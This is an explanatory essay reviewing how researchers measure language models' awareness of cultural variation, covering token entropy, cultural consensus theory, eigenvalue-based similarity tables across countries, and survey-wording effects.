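Saha and colleagues note that their method needs access to a model's scores, which they say closed models don't provide. But *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that some companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, let users retrieve token probabilities, though only for the sequence the model selects and not for every possible answer. Probabilities may also be less informative for models that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes "left" or "right".

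Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, which works for any model. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* gives an example in which a model seemed certain of option D but answered D, A, B, D and C in five attempts, an entropy of 1.92 bits. Five attempts give only a rough estimate. Each question would need more, so a test with hundreds of questions would need many thousands of replies.

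Asking for estimates outright is simpler. Eriksson and colleagues asked four recent models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral. They then compared the estimates with survey answers from more than 25,000 people. The estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

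Within a society, the models spread their ratings across the scenarios more widely than people did. Their ratings seem to reflect that laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, but they underestimate how much societies disagree about it. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it and don't use it well. Stated estimates avoid the problems of token entropy, but they don't settle whether awareness of variation is more than factual knowledge.

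### Would matching every entropy mean knowing the facts?

Saha and colleagues considered a stricter definition, in which a model is aware of variation if its entropy is about right for every possible set of countries. They rejected it because they think such a model would have to know the facts exactly, which would make awareness of variation the same as cultural knowledge.

This is almost true for driving. The correct entropy is 0 for Kenya and India together, so the two countries must drive on the same side. For Kenya and the United States it is 1 bit, so they must drive on different sides. A model could go through all the pairs and sort the five countries into two groups, Kenya and India in one and China, Iran and the United States in the other.

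But it couldn't determine which group drives on the left. If every country switched sides, all the entropies would stay the same. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign a side to each of five countries, and the entropies rule out all but two. One more fact, such as that Kenyans drive on the left, would be enough to identify the correct one.

More possible answers leave more uncertainty. Suppose wedding dresses can be red, white, yellow, black or blue, and the entropies divide the five countries into two groups, each with its own colour. The first group could have any of the five colours and the second any of the remaining four, which leaves 20 of the 3,125 possible combinations. A model could therefore correctly identify which countries share a colour and still give the wrong colour for all five.

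The stricter definition therefore requires far more than general awareness, as Saha and colleagues say, but slightly less than full cultural knowledge. They respond with a much weaker requirement, directionality, which is met whenever entropy falls when the question names a country. A fall of 0.01 bits counts the same as a fall of 0.9, so directionality doesn't show whether a model can judge how much answers vary.

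Researchers could use an intermediate test that checks whether a model's entropy is roughly right for all countries together. It should be about 0.92 bits for the side of the road people drive on and 0 for the number of days in a week. This wouldn't require knowing what people do in any particular country. Saha and colleagues plot this comparison for each question, but they use the entropy across their five countries rather than the whole world.

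### The case for just adding facts

Saha and colleagues call it short-sighted for developers to concentrate on facts, since that may work for a while but won't scale. They mention this only briefly, among the limitations of their paper, and someone could accept all of the above and still favor concentrating on facts.

The view is stronger than that suggests. A chatbot with a complete table of driving sides and the user's location can answer nearly every question about driving sides. Without the location, a model that reasons before answering could check the table, find that countries differ and say so in a single reply.

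Models don't always use what they know. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that leading models reliably inferred a user's background from cues but didn't adapt their answers to it unless the prompt guided them to reason about it. More facts wouldn't have fixed this, but prompting did, and prompting is much easier than training a new competence into a model. Chen and colleagues, whose MSQA benchmark tests only facts, recommend both more data from local sources and better ways for models to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

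Whether collecting facts can scale depends partly on where the facts would come from. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from Saha and colleagues' university, MBZUAI, objects that "the questions are endless". But quantity may not be the main obstacle. A thousand everyday questions about each of 240 countries and territories would yield only 240,000 facts, and large models can store many more than that.

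A bigger obstacle is that people rarely write down what everyone around them knows. Yin and colleagues suggest this is why the best language for getting facts about a country out of a model was often not the country's own. Indians, for example, have little reason to mention which side of the car the driver sits on, so training on more Hindi text might add fewer everyday facts about India than you would expect.

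Asking the user avoids this problem when the question is about the user's own culture. An Indian who wants help writing a story set in Delhi can say where the driver sits. But people often ask chatbots about places they don't know. A tourist who has just rented a car in Nairobi can tell the chatbot where she is, but not which side of the road to drive on.

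## Cultural consensus theory: measuring how far a group agrees

People can tell a researcher things about their culture that nobody has written down. But they often contradict each other, and an anthropologist new to a place has no answer key to check them against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to use the contradictory answers alone to estimate which answer to each question is culturally correct and how much each person knows. This method is called cultural consensus theory.

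Cultural consensus theory relies on people who know a subject agreeing because they have learned the same answers, while people who guess agree only by luck. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about tennis than people who don't play. Romney and colleagues also cite a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants best.

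### From matching answers to an answer key

The model assumes that everyone shares one answer key. It also assumes that people answer independently, so two people's answers match only because they know the answer or guess luckily. Finally, it assumes that the questions are equally hard, so each person is as likely to know one answer as any other.

That chance is the person's competence, *D*. Suppose each question has *L* options, and people who don't know the answer pick one at random. Two people both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/*L*. The overall chance of a match is

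*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / *L*

The researcher can count the matches, so *M* is known. Rearranging the formula removes the matches that are due to guessing:

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*LM* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

For example, if two people give the same answer to 82% of true-or-false questions, their corrected agreement is (2 × 0.82 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.64. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of √0.64 = 0.8. Each would then know 80% of the answers and guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 90%.

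The same 0.64 could also come from one person who knows everything and another with a competence of 0.64. Comparing both with a third person lets us calculate each person's competence. If the corrected agreement is 0.72 between the first and second person, 0.54 between the first and third, and 0.48 between the second and third, then the first person's competence is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9. The second person's must be 0.8 and the third's 0.6. Larger groups have many more pairs than people, so a computer finds the competences that best fit all the pairs.

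The answer key then comes from a weighted vote. For true-or-false questions, a person's vote has a weight of ln((1 + *D*) / (1 − *D*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The weight is 2.20 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.2. One well-informed person therefore outvotes five poorly informed ones, but not six.

Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false statements of general knowledge, for which they already had the answers. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the recovered answer key was right for 39 of the 40 statements. It was wrong about who played Spartacus because most students wrongly thought it was Burton. With only four students, two of whom knew little, the method still got 37 right.

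Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, though. The students' consensus was that Nero fiddled while Rome burned, which can't be true because the Romans had no fiddles. It counted as correct because the researchers' answer key had the same mistake.

### Does the group share one culture?

The method produces an answer key even for people who have nothing in common, so researchers must check that there is only one key. They put the corrected agreement for each pair of people into a square table with a row and a column for each person. If there is one key, every entry is the product of the two people's competences, so the table can be rebuilt from one list of numbers, one per person. Rebuilding the table takes two such lists if there are two unrelated keys.

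An eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern in the table one such list accounts for. The first eigenvalue belongs to the list that accounts for the most, and the second to the list that accounts for the most of what is left.

If four people each have a competence of 0.8 and share an answer key, every entry in the table is 0.64, the first eigenvalue is 2.56 and the others are 0. If they instead form two pairs with unrelated answer keys, the entries are 0.64 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, and the first two eigenvalues are both 1.28.

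In real data, chance keeps the second eigenvalue above zero, so researchers look at the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. A common rule of thumb is that a ratio above 3 indicates one shared culture. The students' eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5. The choice of test is open to debate, and Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) proposed an alternative to the ratio in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

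Romney and colleagues also applied the test to beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people sorted them into contagious and not contagious. The first factor (the list that goes with the first eigenvalue) accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. Everyone agreed that measles is contagious and arthritis is not.

When 23 people said which diseases need a "cold" remedy, their answers showed no sign of a shared answer key. The first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance, and 10 people thought that smallpox needs a cold remedy while 13 disagreed. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share beliefs about hot and cold remedies, as they share beliefs about contagion.

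### The answers and the agreement can come apart

One set of interviews therefore shows both what a group's answers are and how strongly the group shares them. Knowing the answers doesn't tell you how strongly they are shared. Suppose two towns have the same answer key for a set of true-or-false questions, but the average competence is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other. Two typical people would give the same answer to about 91% of the questions in the first town and 68% in the second.

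The theory is less suited to measuring disagreement about a single question, because it treats any answer that differs from the key as a mistake. In Guatemala, 14 people said that tonsillitis is contagious and 10 said it isn't. With an average competence of 0.82, a majority of four votes is enough for the method to calculate a probability above 99.9% that "contagious" is the town's answer. That may be right, but someone planning a health campaign there would also want to know that about four in ten people disagree.

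The minority might also have an answer key of their own. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) describes a later version of the theory that allows for more than one key. The original model doesn't cover preferences either. Romney and colleagues say that researchers need a different kind of model if each person has an idiosyncratic view.

### Applying the theory to language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the theory to compare models with respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks about beliefs and values in dozens of countries. They chose ten countries and 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. Five of the countries have little ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands), and five have more (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States).

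The ten models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B, Phi-3, two versions of Llama and five of Qwen, all old by now. Pothugunta and Lalor used six different prompts to ask each model how someone from the country would answer. This gave 60 sets of answers per country, which they treated as coming from 60 people.

They then analysed people and models separately and compared the results in two ways. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer matches the people's. The difference in variance explained compares how strongly each group agrees. For each group, they divided the first eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which gives the share of variation that one common pattern explains. If the models' share were 60% and the people's 40%, the difference would be +0.20. A positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do.

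These are the averages for four of the domains:

| Domain | Consistency, less diverse countries | Difference in variance | Consistency, more diverse countries | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | +0.121 | 0.80 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | +0.176 | 1.00 | +0.167 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | −0.305 | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | +0.150 | 0.36 | +0.202 |

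On corruption and religious values, the models mostly gave the same consensus answers as people but agreed with each other more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On happiness and well-being in the less diverse countries, Pothugunta and Lalor found a consensus gap, meaning that the models agreed with each other less than people did and mostly didn't give the same answers as people. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but usually on a different answer from the one people gave.

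The models erred more often by agreeing too much than too little. They agreed more than people did in 10 of the 12 domains for the more diverse countries and in 8 for the less diverse ones. The published significance tests only compare the two groups of countries, so they don't show which of the differences between models and people could be due to chance. The only clearly significant difference between the groups was on well-being, where the consensus gap was larger for the less diverse countries.

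The averages for the 12 domains provide a rough check on whether getting the answers right goes with getting the amount of agreement right. The correlation between consensus consistency and the absolute error in agreement is 0.17 for the more diverse countries and −0.01 for the less diverse ones. If awareness of variation came automatically with knowing the facts, the correlation should be clearly negative, because models with better answers would make smaller errors. Twelve averages are too few to rule out such a relationship.

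Pothugunta and Lalor also calculated competence scores for people and models together, treating the models as members of the community. People scored higher on well-being, political participation, migration, trust and social norms, while some models scored higher than people in other domains. As Pothugunta and Lalor point out, competence here is closeness to the consensus, so a higher score doesn't mean that a model understands the culture better. A respondent who always gave the consensus answer would get a very high score, even if they didn't know that anyone in the country disagreed.

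### What the well-being questions measure

The consensus gap may reflect living conditions much more than culture. The well-being questions that Pothugunta and Lalor list ask how often in the past year people or their families have gone without things like food, medicine or a safe place to live. Most people in Germany or Japan can presumably answer "never" to nearly all of them, whether or not they share the same beliefs.

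The models' lack of agreement is also odd, since they surely contain the information that most Dutch people have enough to eat. Some of them may have misapplied the scale, on which 1 means "often" and 4 means "never", which could explain the disagreement. The smallest models, Qwen 7B and Phi-3, often fitted worst, especially on well-being.

Pothugunta and Lalor's measure of agreement could add to the confusion because it calculates how closely two respondents' ratings rise and fall together, not how often they match. Someone who answers 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and someone who answers 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 never choose the same number, but their ratings correlate perfectly. Two people who answer "never" throughout match every time, but their correlation is undefined because their ratings don't vary. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that the method can't meaningfully estimate differences in competence when everyone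 gives the same answers.

The consistency scores are not directly comparable either. The well-being questions have four options, so random answers would match the people's consensus about 25% of the time, not far below the models' 36%. The science questions have ten options, so the models' 48% is much better than chance.

### Can models stand in for a population?

One objection is that 60 sets of answers from ten models can't be treated as answers from 60 people. The theory assumes that respondents answer independently, but each of the ten models produced six sets, and different models learn from much of the same text.

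Pothugunta and Lalor don't answer this objection directly. They repeated the analysis separately for each prompt and each model and found that the domain mattered more than the prompt or the model. This suggests that no single prompt or model produced the results, but it doesn't make the models independent. They also write that their results are not meant to replace asking people about their beliefs.

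There is good evidence that models' mistakes are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

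Copies of one model are even less useful as separate respondents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The consensus test can't detect this problem, because any strong common pattern counts as a shared culture. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) gave a model four personas for each of 20 countries, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. Each persona answered 310 dilemmas about whom to spare in a car crash. With both models they checked, every country passed the test, with typical ratios of 22 to 23, compared with about 9 for the Guatemalans' beliefs about contagion.

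Dao-Sy and colleagues take this as a sign that the personas for each country share a coherent view. But the four personas are one model with four prompts, so much of the agreement could come from the model rather than the country. They also tested their system with the profile of a randomly chosen wrong country. With the smaller model, its answers were almost as close to the real preferences of people in the target country as they were with the correct profile.

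### Agreement among good forecasters

Even independent models might show consensus inflation, because the prompts mostly ask how someone from a country would answer. Suppose 60% of Peruvians think most business executives are corrupt and 40% think only a few are. A model that had learned these proportions exactly would still answer "most", because that is the best guess about one person. Ten such models would all give that answer, so the analysis would show perfect agreement even though Peruvians disagree.

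Pothugunta and Lalor made this more likely by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable answer every time. The other 40% would then show only in the model's probabilities. The study therefore shows that these models' replies don't reproduce the diversity of opinion within a country, but it doesn't show whether the models had represented that diversity.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some expectation of how much they should agree. Models meant to simulate a population should disagree as much as people do. But if each model is meant to predict the typical answer, good models should nearly always agree, and disagreement would be a sign of error.

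Asking the models for percentages, as Leung and colleagues did with people, would avoid this ambiguity. Researchers can also use the theory to compare whole countries when they are interested in variation between cultures rather than within them.

### How much the wording of a survey matters

Any score based on survey questions also depends on how researchers ask them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the presentation of 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the options in some versions and asking for the text of the chosen option instead of its number in others.

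These changes should make no difference, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher who reversed the options could therefore conclude that a model's values are closer to those of a different country.

People's answers also depend on how a survey presents the options. Khan and colleagues chose their changes partly for this reason, but they didn't test people on the same versions, so we don't know how much less stable the models are than people.

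Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With one prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. With a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers, it was still 1.94 times that distance. They conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it.

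The comparison may be unfair to the models, though. The human figures are probably national averages, which would be fairly close together because averaging smooths out individual differences, whereas a model has to choose a single option for each question. Even a typical German's answers could be further from the German average than the French average is.

Leaving out a neutral option can change a survey's result. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a four-option scale without a neutral choice and also found unequal preferences. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The model may still be biased, since it may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer and still lean one way when forced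 to choose. Reporting results from only one of the two scales would be misleading.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before running an experiment, so that they can't pick the version with the most striking result, and that they look for changes that would overturn their findings. They don't claim that surveys of models are worthless.

Pothugunta and Lalor used six prompts, which gives some protection against unstable answers. But all the published versions ask for a number and none reverses the scale, so they don't test either of the changes that Khan and colleagues found models sensitive to in opinion surveys. If some of the models tend to choose high or low numbers whatever the question, reversing the scale could change the consensus answers and how closely they match people's.

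## Mapping 170 countries: does a model reproduce the pattern of variation?

Romney and colleagues designed cultural consensus theory to compare people, but much of the same mathematics can be used to compare countries. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, the 2026 follow-up to Saha and colleagues' proposal, uses it to compare 170 countries based on language models' answers about them.

Saha and colleagues called their measure of variational awareness "neither perfect nor the only way". Their delta measures how much more certain a model becomes when a question names a country, but not which countries have answers in common. Easter customs and currencies both vary between countries, but neighbouring countries often share Easter customs, so someone who knows how people in Spain celebrate Easter can guess a lot about Portugal. Knowing that Poland uses the złoty doesn't help with Hungary's currency.

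### From one question to a table of countries

The researchers chose nine domains, including religion, language, holidays, currency, house numbers, convenient foods and national dishes. These cover all five of the translation scholar Peter Newmark's categories of culture. For each domain, the researchers asked a model the same question about all 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to each answer on a complete list of possible answers, according to MBZUAI's article on the study.

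They then compared the probabilities for every pair of countries, 14,365 pairs per domain. The examples below use a simple measure of similarity called overlap, which takes the smaller of the two countries' probabilities for each answer and adds these up. If a model gives 60% rice and 40% bread for one country, and 40% rice and 60% bread for another, their overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Overlap ranges from 0, when two countries have no answers in common, to 1, when their probabilities are identical.

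The similarities fill a square table with a row and a column for each country. Two numbers calculated from the table's eigenvalues summarise it. Anthropologists also use eigenvalues to judge whether a group of people shares one answer key.

Effective rank counts how many distinct patterns the table contains. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, gave the standard definition in 2007, for use in signal processing. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which add up to one. Then

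effective rank = *e*ᴴ, where *H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

*H* is the entropy of the shares, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. If three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly 3.

The spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. MBZUAI describes it as high when all countries look alike and low when each goes its own way. A simple number that behaves like this is the ratio from the consensus test, the first eigenvalue divided by the second:

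gap ratio = *λ*₁ / *λ*₂

### Four countries, four patterns

These invented examples show what the two numbers do with only four countries.

| Example | Overlap between two countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike: every country gives the same answers | 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | No limit |
| All different: each country has its own currency | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
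| Two blocs: two countries follow one religion and two follow another | 1 within a bloc, 0 between blocs | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared core: in each country, half the people eat bread and half eat a local dish | 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 |

In the last example, each row of the table contains a 1 (the country's overlap with itself) and three 0.5s. These add up to 2.5, which is the first eigenvalue. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 4, so the other three split the remaining 1.5 equally. Dividing by 4 gives the first pattern a share of 0.625 and the others 0.125 each. The entropy of these shares is 1.07, so the effective rank is *e*^1.07, or about 2.9.

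The paper describes four types of domain, and each of these examples fits one. House numbers have few patterns, which nearly all countries share. Currency has many patterns, and countries have little in common. Religion has few patterns, but countries split into separate blocs. Food has many patterns because some staples are local, but countries still share a lot because other staples are global.

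Both the gap ratio and the effective rank are necessary to separate the four types. The gap ratio is 1 for both currency and religion, although religion has half as many patterns. Effective rank alone would put food between religion and currency, without showing that food has a core that all four countries share.

Real domains are less regular. For example, about twenty countries use the euro. If the other 150 each had their own currency, the effective rank for currency would be about 120 rather than 170.

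### What the two numbers leave out

The two scores measure how many groups of countries there are and how much the groups share, but not which countries belong to which group. Roy and Vetterli point out that swapping two rows or two columns of a table leaves its effective rank unchanged. If a model put Thailand in a Catholic bloc and Brazil in a Buddhist one, and the blocs stayed the same size, it would get the same scores as a model that put every country in the right bloc.

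This helps to separate awareness of variation from factual knowledge, because a model can score well while getting many countries wrong. But a model that knew exactly how answers are distributed in all 170 countries would also get both numbers right, so a good score could come from factual knowledge alone. MBZUAI compares facts to the leaves of a banyan tree and the structure behind them to its trunk and roots, but in this test the researchers infer the structure from the facts.

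All the questions also name a country, so a model that knows which side people drive on in every country would have a delta of zero and produce a perfect table, even if it assumes "right" when nobody mentions a country. A model that knows that people drive on the right in two-thirds of countries, but not which ones, would do badly on both measures because it would give the same 67–33 split for every country.

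Random answers can also look like a meaningful pattern. *A random matrix perspective of cultural structure* (2018) applies similar mathematics to the similarities between people, and notes that one large eigenvalue appears even if everyone answers at random. The same can happen with countries. If a model split its probability for each country at random over a long list of answers, with every possible split equally likely, two countries would overlap by about 0.5 on average. This is the same overlap as in the shared-core example, so a model that knew nothing about food could seem to understand its structure. Researchers need to check how far a model's scores differ from what chance would produce.

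The choice of formula matters too. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares effective rank with the participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and concludes that the two give similar results. They are identical for the first three examples in the table but differ when many countries share a core. If every pair of the 170 countries overlaps by 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 85.5 and the other 169 are 0.5 each. The effective rank is about 26, but the participation ratio is only 3.9.

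Five religious blocs of equal size would score 5 on both measures. Food would therefore have many more patterns than religion by effective rank, but fewer by participation ratio. The measures differ because effective rank gives more weight to the 169 small eigenvalues, which reflect only that countries have some dishes of their own.

### What people expected

After piloting the survey twice, the researchers recruited 80 people through the survey site Prolific, five from each of 16 world regions, and paid them £9 an hour. They asked each person to rank the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary from country to country. They discarded replies from people who failed checks on whether they had read the instructions.

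People ranked convenient foods and house numbers near the common end, and national dishes and currency near the country-specific end. The researchers scored the models against these rankings.

The ranking records how much people expect countries to vary, which may differ from the real variation. Students in Terracciano and colleagues' study agreed with each other about their national character but were wrong. Currency and national dishes are easier to observe than personality, so people probably judge them better. But most people have little idea how houses are numbered in 170 countries and may assume that the system they know is normal everywhere. A model that reproduced the real variation could then score lower because its answers didn't match people's expectations.

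Five people per region is also too few to show whether people in different parts of the world expect different things. If they do, a single average ranking hides a difference that a test of cultural awareness should account for.

### How eight models did

Models trained to follow instructions matched people's ranking better than older models did. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched it best, ahead of the 70-billion version. Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters scored about the same.

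GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, treated countries as alike in every domain. The country named in a question may have barely affected the probabilities the model gave, so this result doesn't mean it had learned to associate Kenya and Japan with the same currency.

The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models stop improving at around two billion parameters, but the comparisons MBZUAI describes only modestly support this. GPT-2 differs from the other models in age and training as well as size, so comparing it with them can't show where the benefits of size end. That leaves two pairs of models from the same family, and in one of them the larger model did worse.

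Nine domains are also too few for a precise score. For example, a correlation of 0.7 between a model's ranking and people's would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, because all the models are tested on the same nine domains, but a small lead for Llama 8B could easily disappear with nine different ones.

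Other evidence suggests that larger models don't always do better. Pothugunta and Lalor found that Llama 3 70B was the furthest of their ten models from the consensus in several domains, including economic values and ethical norms. The largest open model they tested, GPT-OSS 120B, came closest on corruption and religious values but not in every domain. But they measured agreement with people within each country, so their results don't show how well either model judges differences between countries.

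If Llama 8B does judge variation better than Llama 70B, that would be good evidence for a separate competence, because the larger model has almost certainly learned more facts. MBZUAI makes a similar argument by contrasting the results with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, where larger models do better. But MMLU doesn't test knowledge of national dishes or public holidays, so a fairer comparison would use the same nine domains. For currency, the researchers could check whether each model gave the highest probability to each country's actual currency, then see whether the models that got more currencies right also had more realistic tables.

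### Are the models wrong about food?

All eight models treat food, like currency, as a domain in which countries have almost nothing in common. The researchers think the models have learned national food as a set of stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbouring countries share.

If GPT-2 treated countries as alike in every domain, it may have put food next to currency only because it put every domain in the same place. In that case, only seven of the eight models seem to have made the mistake.

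The comparison with people also depends on what "food" means in this result. If it means national dishes, people and models roughly agree, because people also expected those to vary about as much as currency. If it means convenient foods, they disagree, because people expected those to be much the same everywhere.

We can't tell from the ranking whether people see a shared core in national dishes. Someone who ranks dishes next to currency might think every country has a completely different dish, or that the dishes differ but have a lot in common. People judged only how much answers vary, but food and currency differ in how much their answers share. In the four-country examples, food comes next to currency in order of effective rank even when a model gets both domains exactly right.

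The claim that models get food wrong therefore depends mainly on the researchers' own view of how food varies. That view is plausible, since rice, wheat and maize are staples in many countries, and cooks in Lebanon and Syria make many of the same dishes. But the wording of the question also affects the answers. Anyone who has to name one national dish for each country will tend to choose a distinctive one, such as sushi for Japan, even though people in Japan also eat a lot of curry and noodles.

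Models could also overstate how much food differs between countries by underestimating the variation within each one. The two countries from earlier, one with 60% rice and 40% bread and the other with the reverse, have an overlap of 0.8. If a model gives 100% to the most common food in each, the overlap falls to 0. The model would be right about what most people eat in both countries, but it would make them look as different as two countries with different currencies.

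People in the same country disagree about everyday questions. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 countries and regions 500 questions about daily life, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. They normally collected answers from five people per question in each place, and the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of 5 on average. Some of the disagreement may come from people naming different snacks that everyone eats, but a model that gives nearly all its probability to one snack per country is probably missing some real variety.

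This would connect the food result with the consensus inflation that Pothugunta and Lalor found, where models agreed with each other about a country more than people there did. A model that exaggerates agreement within countries can also exaggerate the differences between them. Researchers could test this explanation by raising the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more even, and checking whether food moves away from currency in the table. Currency should move less if the model is very sure of each country's currency.

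### Jamaican couscous

Recipes provide a more direct test of whether models know which cuisines are close to each other. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) uses human-written recipes for 500 dishes, with versions from 130 countries in total and an average of 19 countries per dish. Couscous, for example, might have Moroccan, Jamaican and Mongolian versions.

They asked eight open models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 30B, to write recipes for the same combinations of dish and country. They then measured how much each version differed in wording from the recipes of the dish's home country. Finally, they compared these differences with how far apart the countries are in values, language, religion and geography.

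The human versions of a recipe tended to differ more from the original if they came from a more distant culture. The models' versions mostly didn't follow this pattern. Most models reproduced it on one measure, the share of words added to or removed from the original, but this measure had the weakest connection to cultural distance in the human recipes.

Jamaican couscous is one example of where the models went wrong. A human recipe combines Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while a model's version uses mostly Jamaican ones and keeps little of the original dish. This fits the idea that the word "Jamaican" leads a model to use a standard set of ingredients, whatever the dish.

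The prompts may have encouraged this. Carichon and colleagues used words like "surprising" or "original" to ask for something new in seven of their ten prompt descriptions, while the human cooks presumably had no such instructions. Some models were also bad at writing recipes of any kind. About 44% of the recipe instructions from the two weakest models, Falcon 40B and Orion 14B, were shorter than 50 tokens. But the study would show if a model treated Mongolia as culturally closer to Morocco than Algeria is, which effective rank and the gap ratio can't do.

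### Recommending breakfast

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* also used recipes to test whether its scores predict how well a model helps people from unfamiliar cultures. Ten volunteers described their breakfast habits. GPT-4o then played these volunteers in conversations with six models, each of which had to recommend a recipe. There were 1,200 conversations, or 200 per model if divided equally.

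A judge scored each conversation on how well the recipe suited the person and how much effort the model had made to understand them first. The Llama models, which had done well on the similarity tables, asked better questions and recommended more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, even though they do well on older tests of factual knowledge. Aya 8B, a multilingual model, improved only when the prompt told it to ask about the user's background.

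According to the paper's abstract, the spectral score predicted a model's performance better than existing measures. The task is more relevant to meta-cultural competency than a quiz, because the model had to find out what it didn't know about someone. However, although the study included 1,200 conversations, it tested only six models, and each has one score per measure. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between score and performance wouldn't be statistically significant.

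The models also come from only a few families. Llama models may ask more questions because of how Meta trained them to hold conversations, and may do well on the tables for an unrelated reason. Aya's improvement suggests that one sentence in a prompt can change how often a model asks questions without teaching it anything about how breakfasts vary.

The choice of task makes the result harder to explain. If a good sense of how food varies helps a model recommend breakfast, none of the models should have had this advantage, because they all placed food next to currency. The Llama models' good results must have come from the other domains or from a more general ability. A stronger test would compare each model's table for food with its recipes, and its table for holidays with its advice about holidays.

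Seven of the volunteers also rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had written each one. They ranked the models much as the judge had, which is some evidence that the judge wasn't rewarding the wrong things. But they found the recipes repetitive and shallow. Many were clichés or small variations on one dish. Even the top-ranked model may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants breakfast ideas.

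### Checking the table against real answers

Researchers could avoid relying on expectations by building a similarity table from people's own answers. Myung and colleagues did something close to this when they translated all the answers in *BLEnD* into English and counted how many words each pair of places had in common.

Indonesia and West Java, one of its provinces, had the most similar answers, followed by the United States and the United Kingdom, and then Spain and Mexico. The least similar pairs were Northern Nigeria with each of Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. A model's table should show the same pairs as close or distant. Checking this would catch a model that has the right number of groups but puts countries in the wrong ones.

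The counts would first need adjusting for missing answers. Myung and colleagues suggest that Northern Nigeria stands out because of its distinctive regional culture, but people there also gave the most "I don't know" replies, averaging 1.9 per question compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues tried to replace these replies, but gave up on a question if too many people didn't know. With fewer answers, Northern Nigeria has fewer words in common with other countries, so it may look more unusual than it is. Measuring the proportion of answers that two places share, instead of the number of words, would reduce this problem.

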